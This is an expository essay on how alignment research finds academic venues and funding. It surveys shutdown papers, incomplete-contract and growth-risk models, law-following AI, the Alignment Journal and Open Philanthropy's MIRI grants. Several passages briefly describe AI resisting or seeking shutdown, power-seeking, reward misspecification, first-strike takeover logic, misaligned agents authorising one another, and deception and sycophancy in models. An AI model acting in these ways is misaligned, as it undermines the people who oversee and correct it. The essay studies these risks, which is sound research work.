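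The title refers to a puzzle that philosophers had discussed since the 1970s. Death tells a man in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted where he will be and is almost never wrong. Suppose that survival is worth 1,000 and the journey is worth −1. Causal decision theory tells the man to consider only what his choice will cause. If p is his probability that Death will be in Damascus, staying is worth 1,000(1 − p) and leaving is worth 1,000p − 1. He can't settle on either option, because deciding to stay pushes p close to 1, which makes leaving look better, and deciding to leave pushes p close to 0, which makes staying look better.

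Under Levinstein and Soares's functional decision theory, the man asks which output of his decision procedure would lead to the best result. Death's prediction depends on that same procedure, so Death will be waiting in whichever city the man chooses, and he should stay where he is to save the fare. They admit that a full version of the theory needs an account of what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output, and nobody has a satisfactory one.

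A companion paper by Yudkowsky and Soares fared worse. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed it for a philosophy journal, published his report on his blog in 2018 to explain why the theory had struggled to win acceptance among philosophers. He wanted a paper to make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the existing literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one met only the first standard. The two papers defended the same theory, so the subject can't have been the only obstacle. *Cheating Death in Damascus* had a professional philosopher as co-author and started from a puzzle its readers already cared about.

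*Philosophical Studies* has since published many papers on AI risk, many of them for a special issue on AI safety. Thorstad's bibliography alone lists nine from volume 182. They include a proposal by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson to give an AI the goal of shutting itself down, so that it does useful work as a means to that end. Thornley and colleagues object that such a system might misbehave to get itself switched off. Sven Neth criticises another proposed solution, in which an AI treats a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence about what that person wants. Adam Bales questions whether AI systems would maximise anything, and Dmitri Gallow replies to the argument that they would seek power. These critics had to write out their objections in full and satisfy referees, which people commenting on a forum don't have to do. A special issue also improves an author's odds of getting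 a referee who knows the subject.

### Incomplete contracts, and growth against risk

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* fully develops the economist's comparison between an AI that chases ratings and an employee who chases a bonus. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, wrote the paper, which appeared at a 2019 conference on AI and ethics, not in an economics journal. A contract is incomplete if it doesn't specify what to do in every situation that might arise. The parties can't foresee everything, and a court can't verify some of what they do foresee. A reward function has the same defect, because its designers can't assign the right number to every state of the world.

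The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only part of a job, strong bonuses for that part draw effort away from the rest, so a fixed salary sometimes works better. This suggests that training an AI assistant harder for raters' approval can make its answers worse on questions the raters can't check.

The analogy breaks down because people fill gaps in ways that a robot may not. Suppose a firm pays a worker to carry boxes across a room and the contract doesn't mention the vase standing in the way. The worker walks around it because custom, the boss's likely anger and the law of negligence all supply the missing term. A robot rewarded for moving boxes has no such guidance and may walk straight into the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly propose building AI that can consult these norms as people do. Language models have since learned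 a great deal about what people expect in such situations, so a model now would very likely know to avoid the vase, but it might not act on that knowledge when its training rewards something else.

Training also differs from an employment contract in that it helps create an AI system's interests. An employee already has interests before signing, and the contract is meant to make serving the firm worth their while. A badly designed reward might leave a system with a bad goal even after training has ended, whereas a badly designed bonus gives a worker bad incentives only while the firm pays it.

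Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, takes up a different question: how much risk of extinction should society accept for faster growth? The paper came out in *American Economic Review: Insights*, a journal for short papers, about a year after the working paper. In the simplest version, society runs advanced AI for T years. Consumption grows at rate g, humanity faces a constant yearly risk δ of extinction, and society then stops. It chooses T to maximise

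e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption today and u(c) is the value of a year of life with consumption c. Setting the derivative to zero gives the stopping rule

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further spending. With growth of 10% a year and a risk of 1%, society should stop when this value reaches 10.

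The best time to stop is very sensitive to the shape of the utility function. If utility is logarithmic, society should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold, and will by then have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 rather than 1), society should stop after four or five years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of about 4%. If AI also cures diseases, society should accept more risk, because continuing would then save lives as well as endanger them.

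The model makes an argument about caution precise enough for readers to change a number and see what follows. However, it takes the risk δ as an input, so it doesn't cover whether AI is dangerous at all, the subject of most conceptual alignment work.

### What legal scholars added

Cullen O'Keefe began posting about "law-following AI" on the forums in 2022. He pointed out that an AI that does exactly what its user wants will commit crimes if the user wants it to. In *Law-Following AI* (*Fordham Law Review*, 2025), he and three co-authors argue that AI agents should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law, and that developers should design them to refuse illegal orders in high-stakes settings, above all in government. Human officials sometimes refuse such orders, and a government staffed by AI henchmen would lose that protection.

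Because the article was written for lawyers, it had to address a problem that a technical reader would probably miss. The law imposes duties on persons, and an AI system isn't a person, so strictly speaking it can't break the law. The article proposes that the law give AI agents duties without giving them rights or full legal personhood. It also answers an older literature on translating statutes into code by pointing out that language models can read laws in their ordinary wording. The law is a more definite standard than "human values", but its quality as a standard depends on the quality of the laws, and developers still have to get a system to follow it, which is the original alignment problem.

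In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, posted in 2024 and accepted by the *Virginia Law Review*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein start from the possibility that alignment fails. Humans and a capable AI with different goals would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking first, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that both sides would gain from trade as long as peace lasted.

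In a simple version, let trade be worth t a year to the AI, let each year count d times as much as the year before, and let a successful attack be worth A. Peace is the better choice if

t/(1 − d) > A

An AI that can't own anything has t = 0, so current law gives it no such reason to remain peaceful. This kind of deterrence argument is familiar, and the legal treatment added the particular bundle of rights. Corporations already hold these rights, so courts know how to apply them. Salib and Goldstein think contract rights would do more for human safety than rights that protect an AI's welfare, because repeated trade gives both sides a reason to keep trading. The argument is weakest for a system so capable that it gains little from trading with people and a lot from taking what they have.

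### Whether machine learning researchers read them

Some machine learning papers cite Thornley's work. *ShutdownMod* (2026), on a method for testing how AI systems respond to shutdown, cites the *Philosophical Studies* article and two of its sequels. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), which measures how readily language model agents pursue instrumental goals, cites Thornley and Christian Tarsney, whose theorem about power appeared earlier. Both papers are on the same subject as the work they cite, so the citations show that the researchers knew of that work but don't establish that it changed what they did.

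Thornley also took the idea to machine learning venues himself. The NeurIPS site lists *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* and the ICLR site lists *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, though such listings can include workshop papers. Both papers are co-authored and report training runs. Hadfield-Menell did much the same for incomplete contracts in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a 2020 NeurIPS paper written with Simon Zhuang. It models a reward that leaves out some of what a person values. Suppose someone's utility is log x + log y, x and y must add up to 10, and the reward counts only x. Moving from an even split to 9 and 1 lowers their utility from 3.2 to 2.2, and at 9.9 and 0.1 it is about zero. The paper gives conditions under which continued optimisation makes things arbitrarily bad in this way, a result that machine learning researchers can use without having read any contract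 theory.

It is less clear how much influence Jones's model and the two law articles have had. They are mainly about what governments and courts should do, so citations at machine learning conferences may be the wrong measure of their success. Law-following would be the easiest of these ideas to test experimentally, because researchers could give an agent illegal orders and count how often it refuses.

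In the discussion of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai reports that a philosopher who commented on Dai's list of alignment problems philosophers might contribute to thought the problems important but saw "not much of an appetite among AI researchers" for such work. Another participant replied that most of the problems could wait until after people have built AGI, provided that it lets them correct it. If that is right, the shutdown problem can't wait, which may be partly why it found readers in machine learning.

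## Venues built for alignment theory

A philosophy journal published Thornley's shutdown theorems because decision theorists recognised the question as one of their own. Some theoretical work doesn't fit into an established field in this way. For example, a paper defining when a decision problem is fair to an agent that can rewrite itself would be too mathematical for most ethicists, and it would have no learning algorithm or experiments to interest machine learning reviewers.

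ILIAD (2025), a conference series on theoretical alignment, argues that such work lacks suitable academic journals and conferences. Far more alignment research now appears at machine learning conferences and in company labs than in the early years, but it tends to focus on near-term concerns and ideas that experiments can test. The organisers accept that this is partly justified, because capable models have made experiments very useful. Abstract and long-term work mostly stays on forums or in private discussion. Academics complain that it is sloppy and reinvents known results, while alignment researchers complain that academia is slow and avoids the hard problems. The organisers think there is substantial truth in both complaints.

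The gap is probably narrower than they suggest. Leading conferences have accepted several papers that prove alignment theorems, and AAAI, a large general AI conference, set a separate submission timetable for alignment papers at its 2026 meeting.

### From a 2021 proposal to a journal

In 2021 a researcher proposed a "Journal of AI Alignment" on the Alignment Forum. The proposal's examples of work that was hard to find a venue for included the paper that introduced mesa-optimizers. Each of the big alignment labs would supply an editor, and reviews would be public and signed. Authors would explain how their work helped to align AI and, in a separate document, what harm publishing it might do.

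Several commenters opposed the idea or thought it premature. One suggested waiting eighteen months to three years, until conferences were rejecting many great papers and enough professors at top universities worked on the subject to give a journal some standing.

ILIAD's organisers began instead with a conference, which about 120 people attended in Berkeley in 2024. Tom Everitt (ILIAD), a co-author of the world-model theorems, led a track on causal models of agents' incentives. The organisers then took more than eight months to publish nine workshop papers. They had randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. For the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, they aimed to finish reviews within two months and offered to pay reviewers.

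### How the Alignment Journal works

The Alignment Journal is a sister project of ILIAD. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run operations, and eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. According to the Alignment Journal, a senior editor usually recruits an action editor to lead the review of each paper, and the full board hears appeals. The board includes Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose work on incomplete contracts is discussed in the previous section; Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Google DeepMind; and Vanessa Kosoy, who looks for provable guarantees of safety. The seven advisers, who don't normally handle papers, include Paul Christiano, the originator of RLHF, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026.

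The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added a supplement, and Riedel's employer, NTT Research, contributes in kind.

The editors accept papers mainly on three criteria:

- **Correctness.** Proofs must hold and arguments must be sound. Caveats must be as prominent as their seriousness warrants, which can mean putting them in the abstract.
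- **Insight.** The paper must improve the principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score doesn't generally do this.
- **Value.** For at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be the most valuable thing they could read now. It isn't enough that someone might find it useful one day.

The Journal accepts translation and synthesis that meet all three criteria, so a careful reworking of an old forum argument could qualify. It also welcomes negative results, including attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain.

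The editors decline other work without review. Common cases are:

- reports of what researchers found inside a model, with no formal claim about what such findings can establish
- evaluations of a model's capabilities or tendencies, with no theoretical or conceptual advance
- benchmarks and datasets
- training techniques with no principled basis, judged mainly by performance
- attacks and defences that ignore theory
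- research agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys without deep synthesis

For now, they are also unlikely to review papers on governance or AI's effects on society, which rules out most of the legal work in the previous section.

Authors must first post a preprint under their own names on arXiv, SSRN, PhilPapers, PsyArXiv or ECCC, a repository for computational complexity. The Journal makes an exception when the appropriate repository doesn't take that type of paper. Without the exception, arXiv's rule on position papers could prevent an author from submitting.

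The Journal is archival, so its authors can't publish the same work in another journal or conference. But it considers expanded versions of conference papers if they add substantial material, such as new theoretical results. Restoring proofs omitted from the conference version doesn't count. An author who wants to publish in both should therefore start with the conference.

The Alignment Journal's tentative policy on AI, set out in one of its planning posts, is much looser than the NeurIPS position track's. Authors, reviewers and editors may use AI tools and are responsible for any errors they pass on. If a detector flags text as AI-written, the editor has a reason to look more closely but not grounds for rejection.

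### Deleting the model, the dataset and the benchmark

A claim is in scope for the Journal if its significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Theorems, impossibility results and formal frameworks can qualify, as can "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The Journal also welcomes experiments that support or challenge such a claim.

Abram Demski's "Communication & Trust", from the ODYSSEY proceedings, passes. Demski asks whether an agent using updateless decision theory would ever want to replace it with another theory. Such an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. He divides the world into the agent's interior, a boundary and the environment to define a fair decision problem, roughly one that penalises an agent only for its pattern of decisions. He proves that in certain fair problems,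 an updateless agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. He also proves that this trust is self-fulfilling under conditions he specifies.

Deleting every existing language model would not change how important either theorem is. A theorem about a quirk of one company's model would still be true, but it would no longer matter. Passing the test doesn't guarantee acceptance, and the Journal cautions that the ODYSSEY papers are not representative of its scope or standards.

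*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, would probably not qualify for a venue built for alignment theory. The study built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to fix, including deception and sycophancy. They proposed training methods, tried them, and measured the results on public benchmarks. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Without Opus 4.8 and the benchmarks, the paper would offer little beyond the suggestion that AI can automate research when success is easy to measure.

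This verdict is debatable. The methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so much of the result would remain if any single item were deleted. The editors would probably still decline the paper because it presents a set of training techniques and judges them by performance. Chen and colleagues could bring it closer to the Journal's scope by analysing when optimising a benchmark removes the underlying failure and when it only improves the score. The paper's poor fit with the Journal doesn't make it less useful to a company that has to fix its models this year.

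The argument about raters meets the scope criterion, because the tie in scores holds for any system. But the proof is almost trivial, so the paper would probably fall short on insight. An author would have to add a reason why training would favour approval over honesty, and an experiment could then test that reason.

### Reviewer abstracts

Most journals tell readers only that a paper was good enough to publish. The Alignment Journal's founders think this wastes most of the reviewers' work. They also think publishing the whole review discussion makes people less honest and more combative, and leaves readers to follow disputes that the participants later settled. Their alternative is the reviewer abstract, which the journal's website now calls a "review summary". It appears beside the authors' abstract and helps readers decide whether to read the paper.

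At ODYSSEY, one reviewer of each accepted paper wrote an abstract, with a suggested length of 150 to 500 words. The instructions asked for caveats, strengths, weaknesses and the relation to earlier work, but no overall grade. Reviewers had to describe specific deficiencies instead of just calling something weak. Under the Journal's plan, authors need not endorse the abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't agree with the reviewers and editors on the abstract's wording.

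The published examples are frank. In his abstract for Demski's paper, Daniel Herrmann warns that the formalism is dense, that the theorems rely on strong assumptions, and that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". He says the paper's contribution is to clarify concepts. Rif Saurous writes that a theoretical model of how general abilities emerge as AI systems grow contains no training process and that its practical implications are unclear. An anonymous reviewer calls a result on random neural networks by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson a useful but "fairly straightforward extension of known results". Aaronson now advises the Journal, which illustrates why the option of anonymity matters in a small field.

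A reader outside the field could learn more from these abstracts than from the name of a conference. But they cover only accepted papers, so readers don't see the criticism that led to a rejection. One reviewer writes each abstract and may simply repeat their own report. The founders considered having editors write the abstracts instead, but they pay reviewers and not editors.

### Paying reviewers

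The founders expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review and proposed this tariff as a starting point:

pay = q × (100 + 20p) + 100w + 300a

Here p is the number of pages without appendices, and w is the number of weeks by which the review beats a four-week deadline. The multiplier q is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, and a is 1 if the reviewer also writes the abstract and 0 if not. For a paper of 20 pages this gives:

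| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $500 | $500 |
| Bonus for quality | $0 | $500 |
| Bonus for speed | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | $0 | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

For any paper longer than 15 pages, the tariff pays more for care than for speed, because the bonus for an excellent review is larger than the $400 a reviewer could earn by replying instantly. The tariff also makes long papers more expensive to review, which might lead editors to favour short ones. The founders accept this because long papers take more of a reviewer's time.

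ODYSSEY paid less, and its payments did not depend on a review's length or speed. It paid $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for the abstract. The cost was about $850 per paper, based on about 2.5 reviews at an average of $300 each, plus the abstract. For the Journal, the founders consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable, because a typical research paper in the US costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

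In the trial, reviewers were willing to write such abstracts, and authors rarely disputed them. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer authors after the conference, and the proposed speed bonus covers only the first report. The founders noted that payment might work better if it depended on the whole conversation. They couldn't separate the effect of payment from that of the conference's deadlines. When they described the trial, they had not yet paid or surveyed the reviewers.

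At AAAI's 2026 conference, each of 22,977 submissions received an AI review for less than $1. According to the Alignment Journal, survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, including detecting technical errors. But the AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance. The Journal's criteria of insight and value depend on that kind of judgement, which is a reason to pay for human reviews.

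Many government researchers and some foreign students may not accept payment, so money can't motivate them. The Journal plans to let them direct their fee to a charity instead.

### The first submissions

The Journal opened later than its founders had first hoped. Riedel had named April as the earliest date for initial submissions and eventually wanted to publish papers about a month after submission. The Journal later invited selected papers and planned to open to everyone in October 2026. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the Journal was open.

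That day the Alignment Journal's website listed a paper under review, "Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents", about the risks of letting AI agents approve one another's actions. The Journal did not seem to have published any papers by then. The site lists papers once they pass desk review, which is a drawback for authors because anyone can infer that a listed paper was rejected or withdrawn if it never appears in the Journal.

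### Doubts about a specialist journal

Some people in the 2021 debate feared that a separate journal would isolate alignment from mainstream AI research. Conferences were becoming friendlier to safety papers, and one commenter expected researchers with accepted papers to review for the same conferences the following year. Sending good work elsewhere would slow that process. The proposer replied that a journal could accept extended versions of conference papers, and the Alignment Journal has adopted this rule. The rule addresses the concern only for papers that a conference will accept. Other papers would otherwise have stayed on a forum, so publishing them in the Journal takes nothing from the conferences.

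Prestige is a harder problem, because a new journal needs good papers to earn a reputation, and authors prefer journals that already have one. One commenter had heard safety researchers dismiss work only because it had appeared in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence. To build a reputation, the founders are relying on a well-known board, awards for the best papers and a largely technical scope. When a reader asked about very speculative philosophy, Riedel answered that "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning", but added that a journal would be pointless if it excluded the work that matters. The scope announced later includes decision theory and moral philosophy, but most of the senior editors are mathematicians or machine learning researchers, so an author with a purely verbal argument may do better at a philosophy journal.

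The pool of reviewers could also become insular, as it was at the first ILIAD, where the authors reviewed one another. The Alignment Journal wants to use language models to find experts in neighbouring fields whom its editors wouldn't otherwise come across. Any researcher can volunteer to review a listed paper, though volunteers will mostly be people who already follow the Journal. Writing for insiders is a hard habit to break, even for the founders. A reader complained that their first announcement seemed written for LessWrong, citing phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact". Riedel replied that "it's just how we tend to talk" and promised more conventional wording.

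Earlier specialist journals have had mixed results. *Distill*, a machine learning journal known for interactive articles, stopped publishing, and the Alignment Journal has decided against interactive content because it takes too much effort. Riedel prefers the example of *Quantum*, a physics journal that has lasted ten years on volunteers and fees of about $700, which it readily waives. The Alignment Journal plans to charge nothing and pays its reviewers, so it depends on donors. At $3,000 a paper, fifty papers a year would cost $150,000 in review fees alone. Riedel expects plenty of funders if the Journal earns respect and thinks funding is moot otherwise. But earning respect may well take longer than the year its first grant covers.

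It is also unclear how much authors learn from peer review. A physicist in the 2021 debate had received only one useful comment from reviewers across several papers, about a typo in an equation. Another participant thought the most valuable feedback was a suggestion to combine two ideas, which is more likely to come up in conversation than in a formal review. The Journal hopes that paying reviewers and matching them better to papers will produce deeper reviews, but it has no results yet.

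One author's experience suggests that writing a paper can help before any reviewer sees it. *research reflections*, which appears to describe Demski's ODYSSEY paper, recounts how writing it unexpectedly brought several ideas together and made a colleague's earlier mathematics seem urgent. ODYSSEY had a submission deadline. The Journal takes papers at any time, and its periodic awards are meant to give authors a reason to finish.

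## How funders judge work they cannot easily check

The Alignment Journal's reviewers judge finished papers, but a funder usually has to decide before there is a paper. An applicant who wants two years to work out when an agent can trust its own reasoning can't promise an experiment that will show whether the money was well spent. Few people can assess such a plan, and many of those who can are the applicant's friends or rivals. The funder may pay for years of work that leads nowhere or reject one of the few ideas that would have mattered. The first mistake eventually becomes visible because the grantee produces little, but hardly anyone hears about a good idea that was abandoned for lack of funding.

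Funders therefore rely on indirect evidence:

| Method | What the funder learns | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Whether earlier work is correct, new and difficult | Reviewers may know the mathematics but not the problem behind it |
| Track record | Whether the applicant finishes things, and how good they are | It favours people who have already had funding |
| Referral | What somebody the funder trusts thinks of the applicant | People recommend their friends |
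| Prize | Whether an answer exists, before paying for it | Only clearly stated problems qualify, and most entrants work for nothing |
| Small grant, then a review | How the work is going | A year may be too short for theory to show anything |

The case for starting small is easy to state. Suppose full support costs C and has probability p of producing something worth V. Paying at once yields pV − C on average. A trial grant of size s that reliably revealed whether the work would succeed would yield p(V − C) − s, which is better whenever

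s < (1 − p)C

If p is 10% and C is $3 million, a reliable trial is worth up to $2.7 million, but trials of theoretical work are rarely reliable.

### The 2016 review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, made an unusual effort to evaluate the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with a budget of about $2 million a year. In its main programme, "agent foundations", MIRI sought a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. The foundation was considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

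The foundation asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, because their work would show what further hires might achieve. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the written papers, along with four of the foundation's technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The professors and the student assessed whether the arguments were sound, new and difficult, and whether they improved the theory of reasoning. Only the advisers had to judge whether the work would reduce the risk from AI. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

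Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes reviews of *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, a paper about software that has to prove a new version of itself acceptable before installing it. Gödel showed that a strong logical system can't prove its own consistency, so the paper builds a hierarchy in which a program that can survive n rounds of such checks approves one that can survive n − 1. The outside reviewer called this an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The two advisers who reviewed it were less enthusiastic. They expected future AI systems to reason by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems, and one rated the work less promising than usual for safety research.

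*Inductive Coherence* deals with uncertainty about mathematics. Classical probability theory gives the statement "the googolth digit of π is 7" a probability of 0 or 1, because the digit is already fixed, although anyone betting on it would say 1/10. The paper defines a standard for assigning reasonable probabilities to such statements and gives an algorithm that meets it. One reviewer complained that the algorithm's running time grows double-exponentially, and the other wanted natural examples in which it did better than earlier methods.

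The third paper, about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish, got the worst reception. One outside reviewer found serious gaps in the main proof, but thought they could be repaired, and listed earlier work that the paper had missed or misdescribed. The other said it was, as far as they knew, the only paper on unbounded delays. They also disagreed about how hard the results were. One thought an expert could reproduce them in a couple of weeks and write a correct proof in another month or two, while the other thought a competent graduate student would need a day or two.

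Overall, the foundation judged the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total output to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. It concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research the foundation might support.

The foundation still granted MIRI $500,000. Some of its reasons were unrelated to the papers: MIRI had described the alignment problem early and in detail, had drawn technical people into the field, and had spent a lot of staff time on the review. The foundation also doubted its own verdict, because so few people were clearly qualified to give one. It thought any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year could be justified, and chose the sum that would best signal its attitude. Outsiders may therefore be wrong to treat a grant as a mark of scientific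 quality.

### What the academics could judge

Before the reviews came in, the program officer Nick Beckstead had asked MIRI to predict them, and to say what he should do instead if the exercise seemed a waste of time. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, published the forecasts he had made as MIRI's director:

| Work | Bad | Middling | Good | What outside reviewers thought |
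|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that checks its successors | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressed (one reviewer) |
| Probabilities for mathematical statements | 20% | 60% | 20% | Not excited |
| Predictions with long delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | Critical |
| Unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy | 40% | 35% | 25% | Mixed |

(The last column is a rough summary, and the foundation's description of the draft's reviews as "very mixed" may include its advisers.)

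Soares had given the paper that impressed its reviewer only a 10% chance of a good reception. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the delay result incorrect, and MIRI later issued an erratum for that paper. The academics were therefore useful because they checked the proofs line by line, which neither MIRI nor the foundation had managed to do.

The reviewers were less helpful on whether the results mattered, because they applied the standards of their own fields. In the study of algorithms, a slow algorithm is a poor contribution. Soares replied that existing theories of ideal reasoning could not run on any computer at all, so for his purpose a "doubly exponential" running time was progress. The two sides had different aims and neither was mistaken, but a funder who only counted the complaints would have missed that difference.

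Reviewing papers one at a time also hid the connection between two of them. Soares thought that the papers on mathematical statements and on delays were not compelling separately. They interested MIRI because each achieved something desirable and the two methods seemed incompatible. Attempts to combine the methods had already led to "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and improving them over time. This was the fifth result in the review, but MIRI had asked the foundation to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it.

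MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If so, their reaction was weak evidence. Suppose a funder gives a programme a 10% chance of being valuable, and a reviewer is enthusiastic about valuable work 10% of the time and about worthless work 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule:

| Reviews | Chance that the programme is valuable |
|---|---|
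| None yet | 10% |
| One unimpressed reviewer | 9.5% |
| One enthusiastic reviewer | 18% |
| One enthusiast and eleven unimpressed reviewers | 11% |

The last row assumes that the twelve reviewers are equally qualified and judge independently. Under those assumptions, one enthusiastic reviewer is valuable evidence if the funder asked only that person, but almost no evidence if the funder asked all twelve.

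### One favourable expert

Dewey published his own criticism of the programme in 2017. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that mistakes in designing an advanced AI could be catastrophic. But he knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic theory had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. He also thought that good basic science would have won over more AI researchers by then. He considered it more promising to train systems on human examples and judgements of good reasoning, which would leave less for a formal theory to add. He gave a mature version of MIRI's theory about a 10% chance of helping significantly.

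Soares replied that Shannon, Turing and Bayes had produced basic theory of the kind he wanted, and that their work had turned out to be useful to engineers. A later forum post, *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, tried to summarise the public debate and found that it was not even clear what the two sides disagreed about. ("HRAD", highly reliable agent design, was another name for the programme.)

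Dewey did not always treat experts' indifference as decisive. He thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, and blamed its small following among philosophers on communication and social dynamics. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends a version of that theory, appeared in a journal only three years later. He gave more weight to computer scientists' indifference for two reasons. Some philosophers who had studied the decision theory seriously were impressed by it, and the reviewers of the other papers had mostly described those papers accurately, so the reviewers had probably not dismissed the work out of prejudice.

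Even at 10%, he wanted the foundation to support some of the work, since other funders were likely to neglect it. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the grant largely to one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in safety, whom the field and at least one of the foundation's close advisers regarded as outstanding. The foundation had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials and enthusiasm. It remained sceptical on balance, but was now more confident that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". By then it had also made more grants in the area, and worried less that a large one would look like an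 endorsement.

That is a defensible reason to fund an unlikely idea, because what matters is the small chance of a large benefit, not the average opinion. But the foundation had been looking for such a person among several experts, and the table above shows how much searching this way can reduce the value of finding one. The foundation would presumably answer that this reviewer was better qualified than the others.

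A few months earlier, the foundation had awarded a mainstream laboratory $2.4 million over four years (Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017)). MIRI's grant was about twice as large per year.

| Award to MIRI | Amount | Period | How the foundation arrived at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Extensive review, with strong reservations |
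| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | One very positive expert, added to the earlier case |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Pooled judgements of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Pooled judgements of a committee |

In 2016 Open Philanthropy said that to continue its support beyond two years, it would probably need a stronger and "easier-to-evaluate" case, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning work, or some other new achievement. Yet its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) described the pros and cons as much the same as before, and Open Philanthropy repeated this in 2020. It had also meant to provide no more than half of MIRI's funding, a limit that MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) mentions as a condition for any further increase. MIRI (2020) reported that Open Philanthropy's grants by then covered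 roughly 60% of its predicted budget. After its careful review in 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much larger sums with much less public explanation.

The advisers had agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Ten years later, the most capable systems are products of deep learning, and MIRI has moved most of its effort to policy and public communication. This supports the advisers' original scepticism, but it doesn't show that the grants were a mistake, because a bet with a 10% chance of success can be worth making even though it will probably fail.

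In 2016 the foundation also thought that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic writing had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, and it wanted closer ties with machine learning. Ngo later criticised this preference, saying the foundation pushed alignment researchers too hard towards machine learning concepts.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, instead told academics in advance which questions it wanted answered. Its Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, and offered grants of up to £1 million. The fund has since grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

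UK AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most 7.5% succeeded. Staff assessed each initial application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. They then helped shortlisted applicants improve their budgets, plans and "theory of change", an account of how the work would lead to safer AI. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

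About 59% of shortlisted proposals won a grant, and more than nine in ten rejections came at the first stage. UK AISI's *How to apply* listed a deadline of 10 September 2025 and a date one week later for the first-stage results. If AISI kept to this schedule, its staff had to review more than 110 applications a day. Applicants had very little time to make an unfamiliar idea clear, and long conversations like Dewey's with MIRI were available, at best, to those who had already passed the first stage.

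UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits the programme to two challenges: how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. AISI then restated parts of these challenges for each discipline:

| Informal worry | Discipline | AISI's version |
|---|---|---|
| People will have to supervise systems more capable than they are | Complexity theory | Which methods of supervision have formal guarantees, and which are impossible? |
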